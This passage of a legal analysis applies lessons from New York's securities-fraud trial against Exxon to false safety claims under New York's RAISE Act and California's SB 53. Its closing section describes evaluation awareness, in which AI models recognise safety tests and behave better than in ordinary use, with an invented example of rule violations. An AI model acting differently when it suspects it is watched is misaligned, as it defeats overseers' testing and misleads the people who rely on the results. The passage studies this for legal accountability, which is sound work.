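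*Rachmani* also partly supports Exxon. A reasonable investor is presumed to know what a company has already disclosed, and Exxon had disclosed that it kept its project economics confidential. But the tenants in *Rachmani* could find the lender's condition in their offering plan, while investors could not find the GHG costs anywhere. A federal judge in Texas, ruling before trial in a shareholders' suit, had thought that a reasonable investor would probably find the difference between Exxon's disclosed and internal costs significant.

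The criticism is persuasive on voting, but it would not have won an appeal by itself. The Attorney General would also have had to overturn the finding that Exxon's statements were not misleading, and that finding rested partly on witnesses the judge had watched and believed.

### Whose judgment counts under the AI statutes

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 specifies whose judgment determines whether a false statement about catastrophic risk is material. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons, but no such test took place. Whether that false statement is material could depend on whose judgment the court uses.

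An investor is the least likely choice for the person who must find a statement important, because the New York State Legislature named the government and the public, not shareholders, in the Act's findings. The rule that lost share value is not property damage adds only a little support, since it limits which disasters count as catastrophic and has no direct bearing on whose judgment of importance counts. Investors' reactions could still be useful evidence.

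Most people who pay for help with their emails would not cancel because a company had skipped a biological-weapons test, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not choosing a product. If the standard were what matters to ordinary users, the people a consumer-protection lawyer would think of, the ban would fail to cover many of the false statements it was written for. Corporate customers, such as a hospital or a biotechnology company, have more reason to care about a skipped test.

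The general public fits the findings better, but it is harder to say what a member of the public is deciding. People can report a critical safety incident to the state and press their representatives for stricter laws. Beyond those choices, a reasonable person might call almost any bad news about AI important, and the word "materially" would then exclude very little. A court would probably want to connect the false statement to a choice that people could make.

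Officials have specific decisions to make. The office that runs the Act can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the law. An official who reads that outside experts have tested a model may decide to leave the developer alone. Federal courts apply a similar standard to lies told to government agencies, treating a statement as material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision.

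Some New York case law supports giving weight to officials' views. In *Academy St. Assoc. v Spitzer*, the Attorney General had refused to accept a change to a property offering plan because the sponsors left out past lawsuits, a past Martin Act investigation and their earlier sales practices. The court applied *Rachmani* and upheld the refusal. The missing facts concerned the sponsors' conduct, as a skipped safety test would, rather than financial forecasts. But the court decided only that the Attorney General's view was reasonable. At a trial against an AI developer, the state itself would have to prove materiality.

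Considering only what is important to officials would create a loophole. The public has no right to see the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send the office, so a company could tell the office the truth in a summary while publishing something false. The company would then argue that the official already knew the truth, just as the tenants in *Rachmani* already had their offering plan. Since the findings name both the government and the public, a court could close this loophole by holding that importance to either is enough.

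A court could also interpret "material" without asking what a reader would want to know. Elsewhere in the Act, "material" and "materially" describe the size of a risk or how much a model contributes to harm, as in "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". A judge might therefore call a statement materially false if it is wrong about something that makes a real difference to catastrophic risk. Technical experts would then matter more than readers. Until a court decides, the state would be wise to prove both that the missing test made the risk greater and that officials or the public would have wanted to know. SB 53 uses the same words in its ban, so California would face the same choice.

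### Weighing a rare catastrophe

A developer accused of misdescribing its safety tests will probably argue that the catastrophe was so unlikely that the error didn't matter. The approach in *Basic* helps answer this argument, because a small probability can still matter when the harm is very large.

Suppose that five in every hundred new models could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A good test finds four of the five, and the company fixes them before release. A model that still has the ability has a 1-in-500 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in its first year, and the catastrophe would cause $50 billion in damage. All these numbers are invented. The expected damage from one model in its first year is then:

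With the test: 1/100 × 1/500 × $50 billion = $1 million

Without the test: 5/100 × 1/500 × $50 billion = $5 million

The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 50,000 with the test and 1 in 10,000 without it. Although both chances are small, a company that falsely claims to have run the test has concealed a fivefold increase in the risk and $4 million in expected damage, not counting deaths. An official whose job is to watch for such catastrophes would want to know that.

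A shareholder might not care whether the developer ran the test. If the developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would wipe out the whole company, skipping the test costs shareholders an expected $40 million, or 0.008 percent of the company's value. The same false statement could therefore be material under the RAISE Act and immaterial under the Martin Act. A shareholder could still care about the lie, because managers who lie about a test may be lying about other things.

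The developer's experts would attack the inputs, as Exxon's lawyers attacked Boukouzis's models, and the inputs would be easy to challenge because nobody has good data on catastrophes that have not happened. The state should avoid depending on one set of numbers. Since *Basic* calls for a weighing rather than a precise calculation, the state could show that the test mattered even on the developer's own estimates, or on the lowest estimates that a serious expert would defend.

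A more principled objection is that a large enough disaster makes every error material, because even a tiny change in the probability of a million deaths looks important. The answer is to measure how much risk the misstatement conceals. A developer that gets the date of a test wrong by a week has probably not hidden any increase in risk, and if it hasn't, the size of the possible disaster doesn't make the error material. A developer that claims to have run a test that never happened may have hidden an increase in risk, provided the test was capable of finding something.

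Company records can help show how probable an event was. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested looking at how seriously the company's leaders had taken the merger, using evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. At an AI developer, the equivalents might be an emergency board meeting about a test result, or a decision to tighten security around one model. Managers who spend heavily to guard against a danger will have trouble persuading a judge that they thought it too remote to mention.

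### Witnesses for a case against an AI developer

Each of the state's three outside witnesses against Exxon had a weakness. Lamb had an obvious grievance, Garland had not read the reports when they came out, and Read measured importance using a target price set two years ahead. For a claim about an AI framework, the state would want neutral witnesses who read the statement when it came out and had to make a decision that depended on it.

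| Witness | Decision the witness faced | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Official in New York's AI office | Whether to question the developer or propose a rule | Works for the state that is suing |
| Official elsewhere, such as a public-health planner | Whether to prepare for misuse of a new model | Had other sources of information |
| Security manager at a corporate customer | Whether to use the model in sensitive work | Ran separate tests, or cared mainly about price |
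| Insurer | Whether to cover the developer, and on what terms | Was judging financial loss, not public safety |
| Pension fund or venture investor, for a Martin Act claim | How to vote, or whether to join a funding round | Would have invested anyway |

In a RAISE Act case, the state's own official is the most natural witness and also the easiest to portray as partisan. Notes written at the time would make that portrayal much harder. If an official wrote in March that the office didn't need to follow up because outside experts had tested the model, the company can't credibly claim that the official invented the point for trial. An insurer's file or a customer's approval form could provide the same kind of evidence.

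Each witness should say what they would have done, or at least considered, if they had known the truth, which Read's evidence left open. They don't have to say that they would have decided differently. A hospital's security manager who would still have bought the model, but only after another week of testing, has described a fact with actual significance. The state should get these answers in sworn depositions before it tells a judge which witnesses it will call.

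The developer's own staff may be the best witnesses. Rosenthal, who wrote the "real investors" email, was responsible for knowing what Exxon's shareholders cared about, and no one could accuse him of bias against the company. An AI developer's policy team will have written similar messages about why a sentence belongs in the framework and whom it should reassure. If an employee wrote that regulators would worry unless the company mentioned outside testing, the company would struggle to argue later that regulators didn't care about the testing.

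## Share-price evidence, damages and penalties

Lamb, Garland and Read could speak only for themselves, so the state also looked for proof that Exxon's statements had mattered to the wider market. Eli Bartov, the accounting professor who testified about Mobile Bay, studied Exxon's share price for signs that the statements had inflated it. The state used his results to calculate how much Exxon should pay back to shareholders.

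### How an event study works

Bartov used an event study, which tests whether a piece of news moved a company's share price. The method assumes an efficient market, in which prices quickly reflect new public information. Both sides agreed that Exxon's shares traded in such a market.

The analyst picks the day the news came out. From earlier prices, often about a year's worth, the analyst works out how the shares usually move when the whole market moves, and uses this to predict how they should have moved on that day. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the abnormal change. Suppose a company's shares usually move 0.8 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day of the news, the market falls 1 percent and the shares fall 2.9 percent:

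Expected change: 0.8 × (−1.0%) = −0.8%

Abnormal change: −2.9% − (−0.8%) = −2.1%

Share prices also move for no visible reason, so the analyst compares this figure with the usual size of the prediction's errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is 0.9 percentage points, an error of 2.1 points is about 2.3 times that, and chance would produce one that large on roughly 2 days in 100. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time.

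The statistics can show only that the price moved unusually. To connect the movement to a fraud, the analyst must also show that the news was a corrective disclosure, meaning that it revealed that something the company had said was false. If so, the size of the fall estimates how much buyers had been overpaying.

### Bartov's three dates

According to the New York Attorney General's post-trial brief, Bartov concluded that Exxon's shares were overpriced from April 1, 2014, the day after the company released its two reports, until June 1, 2017, and he identified three corrective disclosures.

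| Date | News | Abnormal fall | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2016 | The Los Angeles Times reported that California was investigating Exxon | 2.14% | 98% |
| September 20, 2016 | The press reported that the SEC was investigating Exxon | 1.72% | 91.8% |
| June 2, 2017 | New York made a court filing about Exxon | 1.43% | 94.9% |

A certainty of 98 percent in the last column means that chance alone would produce such a large movement about 2 percent of the time. It does not mean there was a 98 percent probability that the article caused the fall. The state's lawyers blurred this difference when they wrote that the article "caused" the drop "with 98% certainty".

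The June 2017 event, which Ostrager mistook for the complaint, was a filing in the earlier dispute over the subpoena. In it, the state told the court that Exxon appeared to have used lower carbon costs internally than it had published. Of the three events, this was the closest to a real corrective disclosure because it at least concerned the right subject. The judge's mistake probably made little difference because he dismissed the event mainly on statistical grounds.

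### The objections to the study

Exxon's expert, Harvard securities law professor Allen Ferrell, insisted on the 5 percent standard, which only the January 2016 fall met. "You don't shoot an arrow and then paint a bullseye around it," he said. The state replied that the June 2017 result had missed that standard by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a court deciding what is more likely than not has no reason to ignore it.

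The state was right that the 5 percent threshold for significance is arbitrary. But Bartov's report covered four dates, including an earlier one in November 2015 that the state did not claim as a correction. Testing four dates on which nothing happened gives about a 19 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁴). However, all four movements were falls, and two besides January's came close to the threshold, so luck is not a very good explanation. News of investigations probably hurt Exxon's shares.

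Ferrell also ran the study with an industry control, which compares a company's share price with those of others in its industry as well as with the whole market. Most oil companies' shares fall when oil gets cheaper, and without this control, such a fall can look like a reaction to news about one company. With the control, the June 2017 fall was not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.

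The Los Angeles Times published its article on January 20, 2016, three and a half hours before the market opened. American crude closed that day below $27 a barrel for the first time in more than twelve years. Both experts still found a significant fall in Exxon's shares by the close of trading, and according to the state, Ferrell admitted he had no other explanation for it. He argued for measuring the reaction only up to the market's opening, because the article was already out by then, but his only support was one unpublished paper. Bartov answered that prices take time to reflect news even in an efficient market, and the judge accepted that measuring from one day's close to the next was the standard method.

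So the state had one solid statistical result. It had much more trouble showing that the news had corrected anything.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California was investigating whether Exxon had lied about "the risk to its business from climate change". Ferrell said that the article was about climate science and had nothing to do with the two carbon costs. He overstated this, since Exxon's reports were about risk to its business. But an investor who read the article would not have learned that Exxon assumed a carbon cost of under $5 a ton in Alberta.

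None of the three events included an admission by Exxon. Ferrell argued that treating a share-price fall caused by an investigation as evidence of wrongdoing was circular, because an investigation is bad news even for an innocent company. Ostrager agreed, citing federal appeals court rulings that news of an investigation, "without more", is not a corrective disclosure. The state cited other federal decisions that treated such news as a partial disclosure if the market could link it to what the company had concealed.

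These decisions can be reconciled. News of an investigation can be the first sign of a truth that comes out fully later. In Exxon's case, the SEC closed its investigation without requiring any correction, and California had reported no progress. New York published its own evidence in its October 2018 complaint, by far the fullest account of the two costs that investors had seen, but Bartov did not include that day among his three events. New York could have argued that its June 2017 filing had already revealed the main point. Even so, a clear fall in the share price in October 2018 would have been much better evidence than a reaction to an article that never mentioned carbon costs.

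The judge was also troubled that Exxon's shares had not moved significantly when the New York Times reported New York's own investigation on its front page in November 2015. If investors had learned then that Exxon might have misled them, it is hard to see why similar news from California ten weeks later would have shocked them. The state answered that the truth can come out in stages. It also pointed to a shareholder case against Signet Jewelers in which a federal judge had rejected Ferrell's claim that earlier articles had already told the market everything. Both answers are reasonable, but neither explains why the second article would have had a larger effect than the first. Bartov also conceded that the shares had not moved when the SEC dropped its investigation. That news should have reassured investors if the start of the investigation had persuaded them that Exxon was hiding something.

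### Why the price did not rise in 2014

Ferrell found no increase in Exxon's share price on April 1, 2014. Bartov had not checked for one, because he considered the question "completely unrelated" to his analysis. The judge found this answer perplexing.

A sound legal argument supported Bartov's answer. In a 2016 case about the media company Vivendi, a federal appeals court held that a false statement can do harm without raising the share price, because it can keep the price from falling. If investors already believe a company tests its products, a false report of a passed test will not lead them to buy more shares, but an honest report that it ran no test might make them sell. The state pointed out that Exxon had published the same map of carbon costs in its 2013 energy forecast, so the 2014 reports may have told investors what they already believed.

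However, this argument is hard to reconcile with Bartov's dates. If the earlier forecast had already misled investors, the price should have been too high before April 2014, yet Bartov dated the inflation from the day after the reports came out. The state needed to show either that the price rose on that day or that the inflation began earlier, with evidence of what investors had believed by that earlier date.

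### From a falling price to $1.6 billion

Peter Boukouzis, the former banker who had adjusted Exxon's project models, converted Bartov's percentages into dollar amounts. He used the reports that large institutional investors file with the SEC every quarter to estimate how many shares they had bought while the price was inflated and still held when it fell. He then multiplied that number by the inflation per share. The total for the January 2016 fall alone was about $460 million according to Ostrager, or $476 million according to the state's brief. For all three falls, it was $1.6 billion.

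These totals are much smaller than the fall in Exxon's market value. Exxon was worth a little over $300 billion in January 2016, so a 2.14 percent drop came to more than $6 billion. But most of that was not a loss from the alleged deception. Investors who bought before the deception began had not overpaid, and those who bought at an inflated price but sold before the truth came out had passed the extra cost on to the next buyer.

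The dates of each investor's trades therefore matter, but the quarterly reports don't give them. Suppose a fund bought 1,000 shares before April 2014 and another 500 in 2015, when the price was $2 a share too high. It then sold 500 in December 2015, a month before the price fell. The fund had no loss if it sold the newer shares, but if it sold older ones, it still held the 500 it had overpaid for and lost $1,000 when the price corrected. Boukouzis assumed that investors sold their newest shares first, which gives the lower figure in this example. Ferrell called the totals "totally, completely unreliable" because nobody knew who had bought and sold when.

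The state accepted part of this criticism. It called its figures an aggregate estimate and agreed with Ferrell that the fairest way to pay restitution would be a claims process, in which shareholders submit their own trading records. But a claims process would still require a figure for the inflation in each share, which had to come from Bartov. Boukouzis conceded that if Bartov's study was flawed, so were his own results. Ostrager rejected the study and therefore both totals.

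### What the state wanted besides money

According to Kerschner and Mulry, the state originally sought a court order against further violations, a comprehensive review of Exxon's failure to apply its published carbon cost, damages, restitution, legal costs and the surrender of any profits from the fraud. In its post-trial brief, the state concentrated on restitution and an order requiring Exxon to publish the range of carbon costs it had used in every year since 2014 and those it would use over the next four years. An independent monitor would have overseen this and published annual reports.

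The disclosure order was close to what the shareholders had asked for in 2013, and the state could have obtained it without proving a share-price loss. Restitution did require proof that the share price had been inflated, and the state's attempt to prove this gave Exxon a chance to show the judge how little the price had reacted. Ostrager then used that evidence to decide whether the statements were material. A state with a weak event study might do better to ask only for a disclosure order, although investors who had lost money would then get nothing back.

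### Which AI developers have a share price to study

By December 2026 several frontier developers were publicly traded. Alphabet and Meta had been listed for years. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19. Its shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

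Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days by December 4, far too few to establish how they normally move. Even with a year of trading data, an event study might not detect a real effect. If the standard deviation of the prediction errors were 4 percent, a one-day fall would have to be nearly 8 percent to be statistically significant. For a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the value implied by the opening price, that is almost $160 billion. News could therefore reduce the company's value by $100 billion without producing a statistically significant result.

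A fall in share price is harder to detect when the developer is a small part of a larger company. Suppose an AI unit makes up 4 percent of its parent's value, and news of a skipped safety test cuts the unit's value by a tenth. The parent's shares should fall by 0.4 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. If the unit made up half of the parent's value, the fall would be 5 percent and much easier to detect.

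SpaceX may be closer to the second case, since AI brings in more than half of its revenue (Rogers 2026, *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*). But revenue is a rough guide to value, and SpaceX's AI revenue includes income from leasing out computing power, which a scandal over Grok's safety tests might not affect.

OpenAI has no public share price. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was seeking money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. That autumn OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, and Anthropic had gone public. The two target valuations can't show how much either event mattered to investors. Documents from the funding round would be more useful. If an investment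 fund wrote that it had lowered its offer because of a test result, the state would have direct evidence that the result mattered to that investor.

Investors may not punish a company for neglecting safety. They might welcome the news that it skipped a test and released its model a month sooner. An event study could then show that the share price did not fall, or even rose, after a serious lie was exposed.

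### What the AI statutes would cost a developer

The AI statutes set penalties that do not depend on anyone's losses. Under section 1427 of the RAISE Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The 2025 version of the law set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

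Suppose a developer twice releases a model without the outside test that its framework promises, and each time states in its release report that the test took place. That makes two breaches of the framework and two false statements. The most it could owe is:

New York: $1 million + (3 × $3 million) = $10 million

California: 4 × $1 million = $4 million

New York under the 2025 version: $10 million + (3 × $30 million) = $100 million

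Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, SpaceX would earn $10 million in just under three hours, and even the $100 million from the earlier version in about 29 hours. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $10 million would be 2 percent of a year's revenue, which is enough to notice but probably less than the cost of delaying an important release.

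The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which the New York State Legislature did not specify. If a false sentence stays on a website for 100 days, the state might try to count 100 violations, for a maximum of $298 million. The developer would have a good counterargument, because the legislature put a daily penalty in section 1428 but not in section 1427. Section 1428 requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file or to correct false information. A developer could also argue that a "subsequent" violation means one committed after a court has penalised the first, which would reduce the New York total in the example to $4 million.

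To get more than a fine, New York would probably have to add a claim under section 63(12), which also lets a court order restitution and damages. A customer who paid extra for a model because the developer said outsiders had tested it might get that money back. The court could also adapt the order the state wanted against Exxon, by making the developer publish which promised tests it had run on each released model and give an independent monitor access to the logs. That could be more useful than $10 million, since the public would learn whether the same thing had happened with other models. Large money awards are less secure on appeal. In the Trump case, the appeals court threw out an award of nearly half a billion dollars as an excessive fine but upheld the non-monetary orders.

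Lawsuits by private shareholders may be the larger financial threat to a listed developer. If a $2 trillion company's shares fell 5 percent when a lie about safety testing came out, and people who bought during the deception held a tenth of the shares, they would lose about $10 billion, a thousand times the New York maximum in the example. To recover those losses under federal securities law, the shareholders would have to prove scienter and reliance, and would almost certainly need an event study that held up better than Bartov's.

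## Answering that the statement was general, a forecast or made in good faith

A company can admit that its practice differed from what it published and still argue that it broke no law because its words were too general to rely on, because it was only giving an opinion about an uncertain future, or because it wrote honestly. Exxon relied heavily on the first argument and partly on the second. Good faith was no defence under the Martin Act, but New York and California have both written it into their AI statutes.

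### Statements too general to rely on

A bank that calls itself prudent doesn't commit fraud merely by turning out to be reckless, because sensible investors ignore such general claims, which lawyers call puffery. Ostrager relied on three decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to treat Exxon's statements similarly.

The oldest was *ECA v. JP Morgan*, a class action over the bank's part in the scandal at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Willkie's *Second Circuit Issues Significant Securities Decision* (2009), the court upheld the dismissal. JP Morgan had claimed that it "set the standard for best practices in risk management techniques". The court thought no investor would take this seriously, since almost every investment bank claims something similar.

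The Second Circuit's *In re UBS AG Securities Litigation* (2014), better known as *City of Pontiac v. UBS*, concerned statements that sounded more substantial. The Swiss bank UBS had told investors that it avoided "undue concentrations" of risk, and one executive had said, "We are basically obsessed with risk diversification." Meanwhile, the bank accumulated $100 billion of mortgage-related securities, 16 percent of its trading portfolio. The court still ruled against the shareholders, holding that a statement must be specific enough for an investor to rely on it as "a guarantee of some concrete fact or outcome". A promise to avoid "undue" concentrations set no limit.

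In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer over how it had described its efforts to comply with Medicare rules before regulators penalised it for breaking them. The court called the statements "tentative and generic". Cigna had stressed that the rules were complicated and changeable, and the court thought this suggested caution rather than confidence.

ExxonMobil argued before the trial that its statements were just as tentative, because it had repeatedly told readers that climate policy was uncertain. Ostrager agreed, in places using almost the same words as the company's brief. Judges often borrow from the winning side, but here it affected the law he applied. ExxonMobil's lawyers had shortened the UBS test, writing that a misstatement is material only if it is specific enough to "guarantee" a concrete fact or outcome. Ostrager used their version, which leaves out the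 investor's reliance on the statement.

The state could have objected that "guarantee" sets the bar too high. Under *Rachmani*, a fact need only be important to a reasonable shareholder, and people consider many things important that nobody has guaranteed. The state could also have objected that the Second Circuit was describing private claims under section 10(b) of the federal Securities Exchange Act, which require reliance, while the Martin Act does not. That objection is weaker because, in the same opinion, the court also dismissed UBS's statements about its ethical standards as puffery under two other federal provisions that don't require reliance.

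Exxon's statement that it did not publish the economic bases of its investment decisions also helped it here. Ostrager returned to that statement at least five times. William Colton, the head of strategic planning, testified that Exxon had never meant to give investors the numbers and that the report "was really about concepts". Readers can't treat a report as a guarantee of any particular figure if the company tells them it is withholding its figures.

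That reasoning works for the size of a cost, but not for whether Exxon counted one at all. Exxon had written that it required "all significant proposed projects" to include a cost of carbon. A project's budget either includes such a cost or doesn't, and the budget for the Beaumont expansion didn't. The Second Circuit had left room for a claim like this in two passages that Ostrager didn't mention. In a footnote, it said that UBS's vague statements might have supported a fraud claim if the bank had not diversified at all, or "had an entirely different undisclosed policy". It also cited a case against Lehman Brothers in which a judge had let shareholders sue because the bank had allegedly overridden specific risk limits.

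Exxon's lawyers cited another case that would help an AI developer. Barclays had told the public that it had set minimum controls "for all key areas of identified risk". Its shareholders alleged that it had none for the interest rates it reported for a London benchmark. The Second Circuit considered the statement too general to be material, even with the word "all", but let the shareholders pursue their claim that the reported rates were false. Someone suing an AI developer would therefore do better to rely on a statement about a named test than on one about "all key risks".

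Later rulings have kept the defence within limits. After the UBS and Barclays decisions, a judge declined to reconsider his earlier refusal to dismiss a fraud case against Goldman Sachs. He thought the statements in the UBS and Barclays cases were more open-ended than Goldman's, according to Steptoe's *Judge Crotty Three New Second Circuit Opinions on Puffery Do Not Merit Reconsideration in Goldman Case*. In the shareholder case against Signet Jewelers, the judge held that *Singh* had not changed the law of materiality. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* lists that ruling among several in which claims over compliance statements survived. Pomerantz represents shareholders, so it has an interest in playing down *Singh*. Even so, both rulings show that judges still look at the particular statement.

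### When the law requires detail

No law required Exxon to publish its two reports, so it risked nothing by calling them vague. A large AI developer in New York would take a risk by making the same argument, because the RAISE Act requires its framework to describe "in detail" how it handles the listed matters. If the developer told a judge that its sentence about outside testing was too vague for anyone to rely on, it would come close to admitting that it had not described that testing in detail, which is a separate violation.

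The duty to comply also gives readers a reason to take a framework seriously. The Second Circuit assumed that investors ignore talk of good risk management because every bank can say it without risking anything. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so an official or a customer could reasonably give the framework more weight than a bank's advertising. The developer also could not protect itself with a blanket notice like Exxon's, because the New York State Legislature allows only necessary redactions and requires the developer to describe them.

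The general-statement defence would still have some use. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery even in an otherwise detailed framework. The words "in detail" apply to the framework, but the report that accompanies a new model need only contain "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. The requirement of detail doesn't apply to interviews or blog posts, although the ban on misleading statements does.

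A developer could more safely tell a California judge that a sentence was vague, because vagueness may not violate the state's statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. It required them only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

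### Forecasts and opinions

Exxon's lawyers also argued that warnings such as "where appropriate" kept investors from being misled. A warning can protect a forecast, because a reader who knows the future is uncertain has less reason to feel deceived if the forecast is wrong. But it doesn't excuse a false statement about the present. "Carbon will cost about $80 a ton in 2040" is a forecast, while "We include a cost of carbon in our projects" describes what the company does now and can be checked against its planners' files.

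Opinions are harder to prove misleading because they describe what the speaker thinks. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares using a registration statement, the document a company must file before offering securities to the public. In it, the company said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from the manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

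In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains that the missing facts must concern the company's inquiry or knowledge and conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion.

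The Court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere and the conduct may be lawful, but a reader would assume that someone had checked. The company doesn't have to report every doubt, though. If six senior lawyers approved the conduct and one junior lawyer objected, it need not mention the objection. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* notes that readers must also consider the opinion in context, including any hedges around it.

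*Omnicare* interprets a federal provision on registration statements, so a New York judge would not have to follow it under the Martin Act or the RAISE Act. It would still fit both statutes fairly well because, like the federal provision, they don't require proof of intent.

Ostrager did not mention *Omnicare*, although the first page of Exxon's first report contained an obvious opinion to test under it. Exxon wrote that, based on its analysis, "we are confident" that none of its reserves were or would become stranded. The state could have argued that a reader would assume Exxon had checked those reserves against the likely cost of future climate rules. Exxon could reasonably have replied that it had told readers its confidence rested on growing world demand for energy. The state would also have needed evidence of what Exxon had and hadn't checked by March 2014. The emails about Alberta's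 "massive GHG costs" came later, so they couldn't show that the earlier opinion lacked a basis.

An AI developer's statement that "We judge the catastrophic risk from this model to be low" could be misleading even if no catastrophe ever happens. It implies that someone made that judgment and had good enough evidence about this model to call the risk low. If the assessors had tested only an earlier version, or had asked for another month because the main test kept crashing, a reader would want to know that, and the statement gives no hint of it.

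Disagreement among the staff is harder to assess. If nine of ten assessors rated the risk low and one rated it high, the developer is in much the same position as the company with one doubtful junior lawyer. But the dissenter's view could matter more than the other nine if, for instance, they were the only biologist on a panel judging the risk of biological weapons. If six of the ten rated the risk high and an executive overruled them, the sentence is probably misleading unless the developer discloses what happened.

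"Low" is a vague word, and a developer would say that reasonable people use it differently. The developer's internal papers could settle the question. Suppose its risk manual classes any yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000 as "high", and its assessors estimated the chance at 1 in 500. The state could then show that the developer used one scale inside the company and another in public, without having to prove that 1 in 500 is high by some universal standard.

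### What good faith would excuse

Both AI statutes exempt a statement "made in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances", and the developer must meet both conditions. An executive who announces that a test went well without asking anyone who ran it is not being reasonable, even if sincere. If the executive has a passing result but privately believes that the testers faked it, the announcement may appear reasonable but is not made in good faith.

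The exemption makes the developer's state of mind relevant, which it was not under the Martin Act. But the state's case is still much easier to prove under the AI statutes than under common-law fraud, because the exemption fails if the developer was careless. The state can therefore accept that everyone was honest and still win. Doing so would usually be wiser, given what happened to Underwood's accusations against Exxon's staff.

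The exemption was a concession to opponents of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Those audits could have given both sides evidence of whether a developer's claims were reasonable, but now that evidence will come mostly from the developer's own staff.

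Neither statute specifies who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. The state has a good argument that the developer does. In New York, the exemption comes in a separate paragraph after the ban, and a party claiming an exception usually has to prove that it applies. The developer also has the records and knows why it wrote what it did. The developer would answer that courts tend to read penalty statutes like these in the defendant's favour, and that legislators never meant to punish honest, careful statements.

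The burden of proof matters most when nobody wrote down why the company trusted a test, because the side with the burden will then probably lose. A careful developer should therefore keep a dated note of the evidence behind each important safety claim. An honest note helps the developer whichever side has the burden.

Exxon's employees denied under oath any scheme to mislead investors, and Ostrager believed them. Their denials did not establish whether the reports were misleading under the Martin Act, but they would have been strong evidence of good faith under the wording of the AI statutes. So would the remark by Natasha Lamb, a witness for the state, that Exxon had published the reports in good faith.

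Exxon would have had more difficulty showing that its statements were reasonable, especially after May 2014, when its own specialist, Guy Powell, pointed out in a slide note what the wording of the March reports implied. Exxon could say that it hadn't noticed the problem in March, but its citizenship reports for 2014 and 2015, which used much the same wording, would have been harder to defend. The change it made to its internal guidance in June 2014 would have helped, but only for developed countries from 2030.

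In a large company, the person who writes a statement may not know what the testers know. Suppose a communications manager writes that a model passed its cyberattack test, while two engineers know that half the test failed to run. The manager is honest, but a court would probably still find the statement unreasonable, because a reasonable company asks its engineers before it publishes their results. If the manager's honesty were enough, a developer could protect itself by not telling its writers about problems with its tests.

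### When the model may know it is being tested

The hardest cases will involve accurate test results that are a poor guide to how an AI model behaves in use. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has observed evaluation awareness in its own testing. Anthropic disclosed the problem in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that the model's output sometimes included statements that it might be undergoing a test.

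Suspecting a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. An invented example shows why a caveat about the suspicion could still matter. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times:

Suspicion of a test: 10 violations in 960 runs, or about 1 percent

No suspicion: 4 violations in 40 runs, or 10 percent

All runs: 14 violations in 1,000 runs, or 1.4 percent

"The model broke the rules in 1.4 percent of runs" is true, but 10 percent may be a better guide to ordinary work if such work rarely makes the model suspicious. The 10 percent figure comes from only 40 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. Those 40 tasks may also have differed from the other 960 in some other way that made violations more likely.

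Whether leaving out the caveat would mislead depends on what the developer claimed and what it knew.

| Published claim | What the developer knew | Misleading without a caveat? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model broke the rules in 1.4 percent of test runs." | The model was often suspicious, but the result held when engineers made the tests more realistic | Probably not |
| The same | Violations were far more common when the model was not suspicious | Probably, because readers will take the figure as a guide to normal use |
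| The same | Nothing, because nobody had checked | Possibly, and not checking may be unreasonable |
| "Our tests show that the model is safe in everyday use." | The model was often suspicious, and nobody knew what difference it made | Yes, because the claim implies that the tests can show this |

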